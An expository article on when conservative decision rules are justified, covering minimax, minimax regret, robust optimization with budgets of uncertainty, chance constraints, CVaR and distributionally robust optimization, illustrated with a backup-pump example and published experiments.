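# When conservative decision rules are justified: robust optimization and high-stakes decisions

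## Expected cost, the worst case, and the argument for reserving caution

Decision theory studies how to choose among options when their outcomes are uncertain. A *conservative decision rule* gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Engineers follow such a rule when they build a levee for a flood larger than any on record, and so does a hospital that keeps a second generator it may never start. Both pay a known cost to guard against a harm that may not come. The most developed rule of this kind is *robust optimization*, a branch of operations research for finding the plan whose worst case, over a stated range of possible data, is least bad.

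An ordinary calculation of average cost already takes the size of a loss into account, so using a different rule for large losses requires a further reason. This applies to the common view that conservative rules belong in high-stakes decisions and that elsewhere people should accept some risk because doing so costs less on average.

### Options, states and costs

An *option* is something the decision-maker can do. A *state* is a way the world might turn out, described fully enough to determine the outcome of each option. Each option has a *cost* in each state, measured in units such that twice the cost is twice as bad. Money meets that condition only over a limited range. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) credits Daniel Bernoulli with the observation that the value of money is roughly proportional to its amount when the sums are small enough. If a loss would bankrupt whoever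 bears it, its cost may have to be larger than the amount of money lost.

The running example is a plant that depends on a pump. Its operator can buy a backup for 10. If the main pump fails without a backup, the plant loses L.

| Option | Main pump works | Main pump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the backup | 10 | 10 |
| Do without | 0 | L |

The *expected cost* of an option is the average of its possible costs, each weighted by its probability. If the main pump fails with probability p, going without the backup has an expected cost of p × L, where L is the loss from a failure. Buying the backup costs 10 whether or not the pump fails. An operator who minimizes expected cost therefore buys it when p is greater than 10/L. At this *break-even probability*, the two options have the same expected cost.

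The calculation needs a value for p. Economists such as Bullock and Logan, and before them the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, sort decisions by what the chooser knows. Under *certainty* each option leads to one known outcome. Under *risk* the chooser knows the probability of each outcome. Under *uncertainty* the chooser knows only which outcomes are possible. Many writers call this last case *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.

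### Wald's rule and Savage's

The *worst-case rule* needs no probabilities. The decision-maker finds the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For costs this means minimizing the maximum, so the rule is called *minimax*; for gains it is called *maximin*. The statistician Abraham Wald made it a general principle of decision. A biography from the University of St Andrews traces the idea to his first paper on the subject and records a disagreement over how much he owed to John von Neumann's work on games. At least some debt is visible in Wald's picture of nature as an opponent who sees the decision and then picks the most harmful data (Delage, 2024, *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*).

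Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, calls the minimax solution reasonable, "in general", when the states have no probabilities or the experimenter does not know them. When the decision-maker does know the probabilities, Wald instead treats the option with the lowest average risk as best.

For the pump, the worst-case rule favors the backup whenever L exceeds 10. Savage thought this way of applying the rule untenable because evidence may not change the decision. Suppose a man about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. A new ladder costs 1, a fall costs 10, and a sound ladder brings a benefit of 1. If he minimizes his greatest cost, he throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound.

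The same problem arises with the pump. Suppose L is 200 and the operator has a free inspection that misses one in a hundred bad pumps and wrongly finds a fault in one in a hundred good ones. If she buys only when the inspection finds a fault, a pump that is going to fail costs her 11.9 on average (10 in 99 cases out of 100, and 200 in the other). Buying without looking costs 10, so under the worst-case rule she ignores the inspection and buys.

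Savage's alternative is to minimize the greatest *regret*, the difference between what an option costs in a given state and what the best option for that state would have cost. (Savage wrote "loss" because he considered "regret" "charged with emotion"; teaching texts such as the University of Hong Kong's *Strategic reasoning* also use "opportunity loss".) An operator who buys a backup she never needs has a regret of 10. If she goes without one and the pump fails, her regret is L − 10, since even with foresight she would have paid for the backup. *Minimax regret* therefore favors the backup when L exceeds 20, because L − 10 is then greater than 10. It also gives her a reason to use the inspection, since following the inspector's advice has a regret of at most 1.9, compared with 10 for buying blindly.

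Minimax regret also has faults. When the decision-maker may choose at random, as Savage allows, the rule leads to odd choices about bets. In his example from the early 1950s, someone is offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, that person should toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept, though nearly everyone at the time would have thought the bet a bad one.

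A second fault, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff, is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third that isn't chosen. If L is 19, minimax regret favors doing without the backup, which has a greatest regret of 9, against 10 for the backup. Now suppose the operator is also offered a service contract that costs 12 if the pump works but, because it pays compensation, only 5 if the pump fails. The greatest regret of doing without rises to 14, the contract's is 12, and the backup's is still 10, so the operator now buys the backup even though the only change is an offer she rejects. Savage accepted the point and answered that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say which option is best.

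### What a larger loss changes

| Loss L | Break-even probability | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | buy | do without |
| 200 | 5% | buy | buy |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | buy | buy |

The column of break-even probabilities shows that minimizing expected cost is not reckless when losses are large. With a 1% chance of failure, the operator goes without the backup when L is 200, because her expected loss is only 2. When L is 100,000, her expected loss is 1,000 and she buys the backup. She has become far more cautious without changing her rule. Much of what people praise as prudence in high-stakes work is this same response to larger losses, and it needs no special principle to justify it.

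The main disagreement arises when the loss is large and very unlikely. If L is still 100,000 but the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost of going without the backup is 1, so an operator who minimizes expected cost declines to buy it for 10. An operator who follows the worst-case rule buys it, paying ten times the expected loss it prevents, and would pay the same if the chance were one in a billion. High stakes alone therefore do not settle whether to buy the backup, since operators who agree on the size of the loss can still differ over whether its low probability should count.

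The worst-case rule also has no special connection with high stakes, since it favors the backup as firmly at L = 11 as at L = 100,000. In one sense, though, the rule becomes less extreme as the loss grows. An operator who minimizes expected cost would buy the backup if she put the chance of failure above 10/L. At L = 11, following the worst-case rule therefore amounts to assuming that the pump has at least a 91% chance of failing, which is absurd for most pumps. At L = 100,000, it amounts to assuming a chance of at least 0.01%, an assumption many sensible engineers would make.

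Much also depends on what the decision-maker counts as a state. Wald's states were probability distributions, and he calculated each option's expected cost under each distribution before looking for the worst. Applied this way, the rule ignores probabilities only where the decision-maker does not have them. Suppose the operator is sure only that the chance of failure lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000. Under Wald's rule, the worst expected cost of going without the backup is 1, so she declines it. If the upper end of her range is 1 in 1,000 instead, the worst expected cost is 100, so she buys it.

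### Three things people call conservative

Disputes about caution often go wrong because the word "conservative" covers three practices. One is buying protection that lowers expected cost, as the operator does when L is 100,000 and the chance of failure is 1%. She spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1,000, though an onlooker may find her timid because the pump will most likely work and the 10 will then look wasted.

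Another practice is to give bad outcomes extra weight but still account for their probability. This includes ordinary *risk aversion*, the preference for a certain cost over a gamble with the same expected cost. An operator who counts a loss of 100,000 as if it were twenty times as large will buy the backup at a failure chance of 1 in 100,000, because her weighted expected loss is 20. At 1 in 10 million it is 0.2, and she declines. The factor of twenty limits how much she will pay for the backup, and someone who thinks that limit is too high or too low can dispute the factor.

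The remaining practice is to leave out probabilities, as both the worst-case rule and minimax regret do when the states are "works" and "fails". Once the operator lists failure as a possible state, it counts in full, with no factor to argue about, so the decision depends almost entirely on which states she lists. Robust optimization makes that choice explicit with an *uncertainty set*, the set of data values for which a plan must work.

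An argument for the first practice does not support the other two. Anyone who minimizes expected cost agrees that a large loss justifies spending to guard against unlikely failures. The open question is whether it justifies spending *more than the expected loss*.

### The argument

The case for keeping conservative rules for high-stakes decisions can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

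1. Protection costs something in ordinary outcomes, when the feared event does not happen.
2. Small, recoverable losses average out over many decisions, so a decision-maker who minimizes expected cost each time also does well in the long run.
3. Some losses do not average out, because nobody recovers from them or because the decision comes only once.
4. Probability estimates are least reliable for rare disasters.

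Therefore conservative rules belong where (3) or (4) holds, and elsewhere the decision-maker should accept risk to lower expected cost.

An example from Delage illustrates the first premise. A company extracts the active agent for a drug from purchased raw material. If it solves the *nominal problem*, which treats the estimated data as exactly right, its plan has a projected profit of $8,820. If the raw material then yields 2% less agent than estimated, the profit falls to $6,889. A plan that allows for errors of this size guarantees $8,295. The company gives up $525, about 6%, for this protection, and gets nothing in return if its estimates were right. The protection looks worthwhile here, but if a firm did the same for every uncertain number in its business, the lost profit would add up to a noticeable amount.

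Premises (3) and (4) apply to different cases. A surgeon may know the probability of an irrecoverable loss from thousands of earlier operations. The surgeon then has a reason to weight the loss heavily, but not to ignore its probability. A firm launching a cheap novelty may have no idea how probable failure is, yet be able to absorb the loss easily. Because the conclusion joins the two conditions with "or", it calls for caution in both cases, though the firm may reasonably question why it should be cautious.

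High stakes bear on the fourth premise through the break-even probability, which is 10/L here. To decide about the backup, the operator only needs to know whether the chance of failure is above or below it. When L is 200, the break-even probability is 5%, and about 60 independent trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is lower. When L is 100,000, it is 0.01%, and the same confidence takes about 30,000 such trials. A larger loss therefore means that the operator needs more evidence about a smaller probability. This seems the best reason to think that high stakes and unreliable probabilities go together. It doesn't settle how to deal with an unreliable estimate, since the estimate can be too high as well as too low.

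Savage came close to making the whole argument when he explained when he would accept minimax regret. The greatest regret under the recommended option should be small compared with the regret another serious option could bring in states that common sense does not find nearly incredible. With L at 100,000, the pump fits the first condition well, because the greatest regret is 10 with the backup and 99,990 without it. The second condition brings probability back into the decision, because somebody has to judge whether a failure chance of 1 in 100,000 is nearly incredible, and Savage gives no threshold.

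He also imagined a challenger pointing out that, by Savage's own probabilities, the other option's expected regret is several times smaller than the greatest possible regret under the option he chose. For the pump, the two figures are about 1 and 10. Savage replied that he might not know his own mind well enough to rely on the smaller figure, but could be quite sure of the larger, which did not distress him much. That is a respectable reason to buy a cheap backup, but a much weaker one when the protection is expensive. Savage himself later listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had grown up with, in the preface to the revised edition, dated June 1971.

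## How robust optimization buys protection, and at what price

The argument's first premise is that protection sacrifices something when the feared event does not happen. With robust optimization, an analyst can measure this loss by solving the nominal problem, then solving it again with protection against errors in the data. The difference in performance is called the *price of robustness*. Published values range from almost nothing to about 10%. The loss depends largely on how many separate errors a plan is exposed to and on whether breaking a constraint would be a disaster or an inconvenience.

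### Why unprotected plans fail

Most of this work concerns *linear programs*, in which a planner chooses quantities to minimize a total cost, subject to constraints that each limit a weighted sum of those quantities. For example, a refinery might choose how much of each crude oil to buy, with a constraint on the sulfur in the blend. The weights, or *coefficients*, usually come from measurements and forecasts, so they are seldom exact.

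*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied the effect of such errors in the data on 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of test cases. The best-known case is PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines one of these constraints, which requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387.

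In the optimal plan, one term adds about 104,958 to this sum and seven others subtract about 104,935, leaving about 23, which just meets the requirement. The seven negative terms have coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819, which probably describe some technical process and are unlikely to be accurate to seven digits. If the true values are each 0.1% larger, the amount subtracted grows by about 105, and the sum falls short of the requirement by about 450% of the required amount.

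Seven errors would rarely all go the wrong way by the full amount. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore also drew the errors at random, independently and evenly between −0.1% and +0.1%, a thousand times. The plan broke the constraint in half of the draws, and in 18% of them it fell short by more than 150%. (They give the mean shortfall as 125%, which fits the draws in which the constraint failed. Over all draws the mean would be about half that.)

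A failure rate of one half follows from how optimization works. It uses up any slack that would otherwise add to the cost, so the best plan usually meets some constraints exactly, and any error in the wrong direction breaks them. The size of the violation depends on the problem. With errors of only 0.01%, 13 of the 90 NETLIB problems had a constraint that failed by more than 50%, and in PILOT4 the worst violation reached 210,000%. This kind of fragility is common, but the other 77 problems stayed below 50%.

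Protecting against these errors at a level of 0.1% made the plan less than 1% worse than the nominal one in every NETLIB problem. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wrote that such plans "nearly lose nothing in optimality" and called the result surprising.

In Delage's example, which also appears in the book by Ben-Tal and colleagues, a drug company can buy two raw materials. One supplies the active agent at $9,995 per gram and the other at $10,000, so the nominal plan uses only the cheaper one. But the agent content of the cheaper material varies by 2%, against 0.5% for the other, and the protected plan switches entirely to the steadier material. Protection costs little here because a nearly equivalent plan was available for only $5 more per gram of active agent.

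The same example shows a weakness in the usual measure of the price of robustness, by which the company gives up about 6% of its projected profit for protection. Suppose the agent content is equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below its estimate. The nominal plan then earns a little under $7,900 on average, because a shortage cuts production and a surplus brings in nothing extra. The protected plan guarantees about $400 more, so even a manager who cared only about expected profit would prefer it. The 6% is a loss only relative to the projected profit, which the nominal plan fails to reach half the time. The first premise still holds, since the company does earn less if its estimates are right, but a positive price of robustness does not show that protection raises expected cost.

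### From full protection to a budget of uncertainty

Consider a constraint under which a weighted sum may not exceed a limit b:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

The planner chooses the quantities x, and the coefficients a are estimates. If the true value of coefficient j lies within dⱼ of its estimate, an error in it can raise the left-hand side by at most eⱼ = dⱼ|xⱼ|. Every robust method leaves room below the limit for such increases, but how much room varies by method.

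Ben-Tal and colleagues credit A. L. Soyster with the earliest version, published in 1973. Soyster's method leaves room for every error at once:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (e₁ + … + eₙ) ≤ b

No combination of errors within the stated ranges can break this constraint, and the problem remains a linear program. But the planner sacrifices some performance to guard against an unlikely coincidence. If a constraint has 100 independent coefficients, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all of them err in the harmful direction is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Ben-Tal and colleagues count only two more publications on the subject in the next two decades, before several groups revived it around 1997.

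One product of that revival was the *ellipsoidal* uncertainty set. It allows one coefficient to be far from its estimate, or many to be slightly off, but not all of them to be at their worst together. The protected constraint becomes

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + Ω√(e₁² + … + eₙ²) ≤ b

where the planner picks the number Ω to set the amount of protection. With 100 terms that could each rise by 1, Soyster's constraint leaves room for an increase of 100, while an ellipsoid with Ω = 3 leaves room for 30. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is about 1% for Ω = 3. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, showed that the protected problem is a conic quadratic program. Computers can solve such programs efficiently, but the square root means that the problem is no longer linear. That makes it harder to solve when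 some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to build a plant.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, found a way to keep the problem linear. Their planner sets a *budget of uncertainty*, written Γ, which limits how many coefficients she assumes will go wrong at once. The protected constraint is

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (the sum of the Γ largest eⱼ) ≤ b

A budget Γ of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget of n, the number of uncertain terms, gives Soyster's. If Γ is not a whole number, only a fraction of the next-largest error counts. For example, if five terms could rise by 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1, full protection leaves room for a total rise of 26, while a budget of 2 leaves room for 18, the sum of the two largest.

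The plan determines which errors are largest, so it is not obvious how to write the sum of the Γ largest in a linear program. Bertsimas and Sim add nonnegative variables z and p₁, …, pₙ, require z + pⱼ ≥ eⱼ for every j, and write the protection as Γz + p₁ + … + pₙ. The smallest possible value of this expression is the sum of the Γ largest errors. In the example, z = 8 and p₁ = 2 give 2 × 8 + 2 = 18. The additions are all linear, so ordinary software can solve the protected problem, including versions with all-or-nothing decisions.

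### What the budget guarantees

If no more than Γ coefficients go wrong, the constraint holds for certain. If more do, it may still hold, because errors in the planner's favor offset some of the harmful ones. Bertsimas and Sim proved that, for independent and symmetric errors,

probability of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

where n is the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint. The planner doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the errors, and the bound holds whatever plan she ends up with.

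The formula takes this form because independent errors partly cancel. Their sum typically grows in proportion to √n, so a budget of a few times √n covers nearly every case. Setting the bound to 1% and solving for Γ gives the following budgets.

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Budget Γ for at most a 1% chance of violation | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (full protection) | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
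| 100 | 30.3 | 30% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 7% |

With five coefficients, the planner has to protect against all of them taking their worst values at once. If each is equally likely to be at either end of its range, this happens once in 32 times, or about 3%, which is above the 1% she was willing to accept. With 2,000 coefficients, she can ignore most of the possible errors and still have the same guarantee.

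Choosing Γ from a table like this brings probability back into a method that seemed not to use it. The planner still solves a worst-case problem, but her uncertainty set leaves out combinations of errors that she considers too unlikely to guard against. In practice, budgeted protection gives bad outcomes extra weight while still accounting for their probability. Soyster's version accounts for probability only in the choice of the ranges.

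The guarantee also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the 2,000 errors have a common cause, such as one faulty instrument or one bad harvest, so that they rise and fall together. If the terms are of equal size and the common error is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, a plan with a budget of 136 breaks the constraint whenever the error exceeds about 7% of its maximum, which happens about 47% of the time instead of 1%. Asymmetric errors also weaken the guarantee. Construction costs, for example, overrun their estimates more often than they undershoot them.

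### The price in three experiments

Bertsimas and Sim measured the price of robustness in three problems. In the first, a planner chooses among 200 items to pack the most valuable load that stays within a weight limit. Each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%. Without protection the load is worth 5,592. With the chance of exceeding the limit held below 0.6%, it is worth 5,506, a loss of 1.5%. Full protection brings it down to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. (The exponential formula would set the budget at about 45 for the 0.6% guarantee. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, under which about 37 is enough.)

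The second problem is an investment in 150 stocks, where the stocks with higher expected returns also vary more. An investor who considers only expected return puts all her money into the stock with the highest expected return. She expects to get back 1.200 for each unit invested, but in the worst simulated outcome she gets 0.911, a loss of about 9%. With a budget of 5, she spreads the money so that bad results in five stocks do limited damage. Her expected return falls to 1.184 and the worst simulated return rises to 1.093, an average gain of about 11 percentage points in the worst result for each point of expected return she gives up.

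In the same problem, very large budgets add little protection for the return they give up. Raising Γ from 40 to 45 lowers the investor's expected return by another 0.018 and raises the worst simulated return by only 0.002. She gave up less expected return to raise the worst return by the first 0.182. Once she assumes that so many stocks will do badly together, spreading the money no longer helps enough, and the best plan is to hold the single steadiest stock.

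The results for PILOT4 were less encouraging. Bertsimas and Sim let its uncertain coefficients err by up to 2%, and full protection made the objective about 7% worse. A smaller budget of uncertainty reduced this loss very little unless the planner accepted a high chance of violating a constraint. They attribute this to each constraint having at most 28 uncertain coefficients. Few errors cancel in such a short sum, so a plan that is safe with high probability is close to one that is safe in every case.

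The 7% is consistent with the earlier finding that protection made plans less than 1% worse throughout NETLIB, since the errors here were 20 times as large. Roos and den Hertog (2020), in *Reducing conservatism in robust optimization*, point out that even with errors of 1%, some protected NETLIB plans are up to 10% worse than the nominal ones. In their own tests with 1% errors in the constraint limits, five of 61 problems had no fully protected plan.

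These results favor caution most clearly when a plan faces many small, independent errors, but high-stakes decisions often involve other kinds of uncertainty. The plant operator with one pump faces a single uncertain event, so she cannot save money by assuming that only some pumps will fail. She has to decide whether to cover the failure, and no choice of uncertainty set will make the backup cheaper.

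### Hard and soft constraints

All the methods so far treat constraints as *hard*, meaning that the planner cannot tolerate any violation while the data stay within the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues list this as one of three assumptions behind basic robust optimization. The other two are that the planner must fix every decision before she learns the true data, and that she is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall within the uncertainty set.

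Some constraints cannot be violated even slightly, such as the load a bridge has to bear. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) had in mind structures such as trusses and processes in which a violation may cause an explosion. Engineers who design railroad bridges commonly add 30 to 50% to dimensions such as the thickness of bars, to allow for flaws in their models and rare conditions. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that the robust approach makes such margins easy to widen, because an engineer can enlarge the uncertainty set. In a purely probabilistic model, she can make one scenario more likely only by making others less likely.

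Even for a bridge, the guarantee holds only inside the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, proposed a version that also limits how fast performance may deteriorate outside the set. The constraint must hold in full for data inside the set, and beyond it the permitted violation grows in proportion to the distance from the set, which suits a structure that should bend before it breaks.

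Many other constraints are *soft*. A department that overruns its budget by 1% has to find the money or explain itself, and then carries on. The packing problem shows roughly how much value is lost by treating such a limit as hard. Let C be the loss from an overweight load, in the same units as the value of the items. The unprotected load comes very close to the limit and exceeds it about half the time. Partial protection gives up 86 units of value and removes nearly all of that risk, so it is worthwhile if C is more than about 175, or 3% of the value of the load. Full protection gives up another 223 and removes a remaining risk of at most 0.6%. On expected loss alone, that is worthwhile only if C is above 37,000, more than six times the value of everything packed.

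C is far below 37,000 for a parcel service that would have to leave a box behind, but it could be far above that for an aircraft that might fail to take off safely. A planner who treats the constraint as hard doesn't compare C with 37,000 and acts as though C were infinite.

Roos and den Hertog argue that robust plans are often too conservative because planners treat soft constraints as hard, and because the standard method protects each constraint separately, as if the worst cases for all of them could occur at the same time.

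In an example adapted from the book by Ben-Tal and colleagues, two depots each serve one town. Combined demand will be at most 100 units, but all of it could come from either town. If no shortage is tolerable and the depots cannot share stock, each has to hold 100, an expensive but necessary total of 200. Suppose instead that the planner can accept a total shortage of 20 units. If she gives each depot a fixed share of that allowance, the depots still need 180 units between them, because this method protects against both towns wanting 100 at once, which cannot happen. If she limits the total shortage directly, 80 units at each depot are enough, for a total of 160.

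She can do better still if she doesn't have to commit stock to each town in advance. If she keeps 100 units in a central warehouse and sends the truck out once the orders are in, neither town ever goes short. In this example, assuming that every decision must be made before the data arrive doubles the price of full protection.

Roos and den Hertog propose a remedy that works like the limit of 20 units. They add up the violations of all the constraints and cap the total. Because this total is hard to compute with for large problems, they instead cap its expected value under the least favorable probability distribution that fits what the planner knows about the data. Protecting against a set of distributions instead of a set of data values is called *distributionally robust optimization*. The planner has to supply the range of each uncertain quantity, its mean and its average distance from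 the mean, which she can often estimate from past records. The method also requires the plan to satisfy every constraint if the estimates turn out to be right.

In their 61 test problems with uncertain limits, the first part of the protection usually worsened the objective much less than the last part did. Accepting an objective 1% worse than the nominal one removed more than 90% of the worst-case expected violation in 47 of the problems. The contrast was sharper in two problems with uncertain coefficients, e226 and greenbea, where full protection worsened the objective by 2.9% and 5.1%, respectively, but accepting a 0.1% increase removed over 80% of the violation.

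Most of the saving seems to come from softening the constraints, and little from treating them together. Roos and den Hertog acknowledge that, with the settings used in their 61 tests, their method is equivalent to a simpler one that gives each constraint its own allowance and caps the total. The depot example suggests that treating constraints together could save more when demands are closely linked, but the tests do not measure this.

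Their method adds up violations across constraints, which makes sense only if a unit of violation in one constraint is about as bad as a unit in another. This limits its use in high-stakes work. Roos and den Hertog did not know what the constraints in the test problems represented, so they scaled them all to the same size. A planner who distributes goods can often accept this, since a missed delivery does about as much harm in one town as in another. An engineer cannot offset an overloaded beam with spare strength in a different one, so the money saved would not justify using the cheaper plan.

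## Rules between the average and the worst case

With a budget of uncertainty, a planner can move gradually from the nominal problem to full protection. She can also adjust how conservative other rules are. In a chance constraint, she sets how often a plan may fail; in conditional value at risk, what share of outcomes counts as bad; and in distributionally robust optimization, how far the true probabilities may lie from her estimates.

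### Limiting how often a plan fails

A *chance constraint* requires a plan to meet some condition with at least a stated probability. A parcel service might consider only loads with at most a 1% chance of exceeding the weight limit, and then choose the most valuable of them. In symbols, a plan x has to satisfy

P(x fails) ≤ δ

where the planner chooses δ, the chance of failure she will tolerate. Setting δ to 0 makes the constraint hard. Bertsimas and Sim's formula for the budget of uncertainty offers one way to satisfy such a constraint without knowing the full distribution of the errors.

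Unlike the worst-case rule, a chance constraint takes into account how likely a failure is, but it ignores how bad the failure would be. Suppose the plant operator sets δ at 1%. If her pump has a 1% chance of failing, she may go without the backup, and she does so because it is cheaper, whether L is 200 or 100,000. If the chance is 2%, she has to buy the backup, even when L is 11 and her expected loss is only 0.22.

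A constraint that limits only the probability of failure can lead a planner to choose an option whose failure is far more damaging. Suppose two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing. The plant loses 200 if the first fails and 100,000 if the second fails, because the second floods the building. If both pumps satisfy the constraint, a planner who looks only for the lowest price will choose the second if it costs 1 less, although it adds 998 to her expected loss.

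She could avoid this by choosing δ to suit the loss. With δ = 10/L, the constraint leads to the same decision about the backup as minimizing expected cost. But that works only because every pump failure costs the same amount. A reservoir can fall short of demand by 1% or by 60%, and no single δ is right for both.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes the size of a failure into account. The decision-maker picks a share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and calculates the average cost within that share. She then chooses the option for which this average is lowest. A share of 100% gives the expected cost, and as the share shrinks toward zero CVaR approaches the worst case. (Many writers label CVaR by the share they leave out, so "95% CVaR" means the average of the worst 5%.)

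A pump has a 1% chance of failing and causing a loss of 200, so the expected loss is 2. The worst 5% of outcomes include the 1% in which the pump fails and 4% in which it works and nothing is lost. The average loss over that 5%, its CVaR, is 200/5, or 40. Buying the backup costs 10 in every outcome, so its CVaR is 10 whatever percentage is used.

| Share of outcomes averaged | CVaR without the backup | Decision |
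|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | do without |
| 50% | 4 | do without |
| 20% | 10 | indifferent |
| 5% | 40 | buy |
| 1% or less | 200 | buy |

The operator's choice of share therefore decides whether she buys, and nothing about the pump tells her which share to use.

As long as the share of worst outcomes being averaged is larger than the chance of failure, CVaR is the expected loss divided by that share. Averaging over the worst 5% therefore multiplies the expected loss by 20. This operator makes the same choices as the risk-averse operator who counted a loss as twenty times as large, and the share sets the same kind of limit on her spending.

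CVaR is also convenient to compute. For a share s, it equals the smallest value, over all thresholds z, of

z + (average amount by which the cost exceeds z) / s

For the pump with s = 5%, the best threshold is 0, which gives 2/0.05 = 40. The expression has the same structure as the one Bertsimas and Sim used to add up the largest errors. A planner who has a linear nominal problem and works from a list of possible outcomes can therefore minimize CVaR with ordinary linear programming software.

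CVaR is itself a kind of worst case. It equals the highest expected cost under any probability distribution that multiplies no outcome's estimated probability by more than 1/s, an expression that *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) gives alongside the first. When the share s is 5%, the factor is 20, so the 1% chance of failure can rise to 20%, and CVaR is 20% of 200, or 40. When s is 20%, the factor is 5, so the chance can rise only to 5%, and CVaR is 10.

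The operator might therefore use CVaR because she trusts her estimate of 1% and dislikes large losses, or because she does not mind large losses but suspects that the estimate is up to twenty times too low. (Economists call an aversion to unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.) Her decision about this pump is the same either way, but ten thousand more hours of test data would be a reason to reduce the factor of twenty only if she distrusts the estimate.

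CVaR also cannot protect a decision maker against a kind of failure she left out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

### Worst cases over probability distributions

Distributionally robust optimization extends this idea to other ways an estimate may be wrong. The decision-maker starts with an estimated distribution P and defines a set of distributions around it that she considers possible. For each option, she finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then follows Wald's rule by choosing the option for which it is lowest. This amounts to minimizing expected loss if the set contains only P, and to the worst-case rule if it contains every distribution.

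One way to define the set is to limit how much probability an imagined opponent can move from some outcomes to others. If the limit is ε/2, the most harmful move is to take that amount from the cheapest outcome and give it to the most expensive one. The expected cost then rises by

(ε/2) × (highest cost − lowest cost)

Without the backup, the operator's costs range from 0 to 200, so her worst expected cost is 2 + 100ε. With the backup, it is 10. She therefore buys the backup when ε is above 0.08. At that level, the opponent can move more than four percentage points of probability and raise the chance of failure above 5%, the break-even probability for this pump.

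Gotoh, Kim and Lim generalize from calculations like this one. Let V(ε, x) be the worst expected cost of option x over a set of size ε. Its value at ε = 0 is the ordinary expected cost. They define the *worst-case sensitivity* of the option, S(x), as the rate at which V rises when the set begins to grow:

S(x) = the limit, as ε approaches 0, of [V(ε, x) − V(0, x)] / g(ε)

Here g(ε) is a scale that depends on the type of set, and in the example it is just ε. Rearranging the definition gives, for small sets,

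V(ε, x) ≈ expected cost of x + g(ε) × S(x)

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the left-hand side. For small sets, this is almost the same as minimizing the right-hand side, which contains no worst case. ε determines how much extra expected cost the planner will accept for a given reduction in sensitivity to errors in her model. For the pump, S is 100 without the backup and 0 with it.

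Another common family of sets limits the distance from P using a *smooth divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For these sets, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. Suppose the opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 + d, where d may differ between outcomes but averages zero under P. The expected cost then rises by the covariance between d and the cost, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. For small changes, a smooth divergence grows with the average square of d, so a set of size ε limits the standard deviation of d to an amount proportional to √ε. The worst expected cost therefore rises in proportion to √ε times the standard deviation of the cost.

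Each type of set has its own measure of sensitivity.

| What the set limits | What the planner trades against expected cost |
|---|---|
| Probability moved between outcomes | half the difference between the highest and lowest cost |
| Smooth divergence from the estimate | standard deviation of the cost, times a constant |
| Factor by which any probability may grow | expected cost minus the lowest cost |
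| Weight given to CVaR in a blend with expected cost | CVaR minus expected cost |

The third row is the set behind CVaR, starting from a factor of 1. If no probability may grow by more than 1%, the opponent does the most harm by moving probability from the best outcomes to all the others. A planner who uses a small set of this type therefore reduces the gap between her average and her best outcome, even if she is worried about the worst outcomes.

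An inventory problem from the same work shows how much this can matter. A shop buys an item for 2, sells it for 10, and loses another 4 for every unit that customers want but cannot get. Demand is usually small but occasionally very large. On 100 simulated demands, the order with the lowest average cost is 24 units, and the worst outcomes are those in which demand far exceeds the stock. With a set based on a smooth divergence, the shop orders 44 units, which reduces these shortages. With a set of the third type, it orders only 18. This robust order lowers the shop's highest profits and makes the worst shortages larger than if the shop had simply minimized average cost.

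### Is the method too conservative?

Protection costs a lot of expected profit in the inventory problem. A small uncertainty set reduces the sensitivity by about 10%, from 211 to 190, but it also reduces expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. (Gotoh and colleagues report the reduction in sensitivity as 7.7%, which does not match their figures.) At an order of 44 units, expected profit is down to 3.3, but the sensitivity is still 186.

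Gotoh and colleagues nevertheless deny that distributionally robust optimization is inherently too conservative. As the planner increases the size of the set from zero, the solutions trace a curve of nearly the best available combinations of expected cost and sensitivity, and she can choose any point on it. The curve is steep here because of the shop's prices and demand, and the same method could produce a much flatter curve for another shop.

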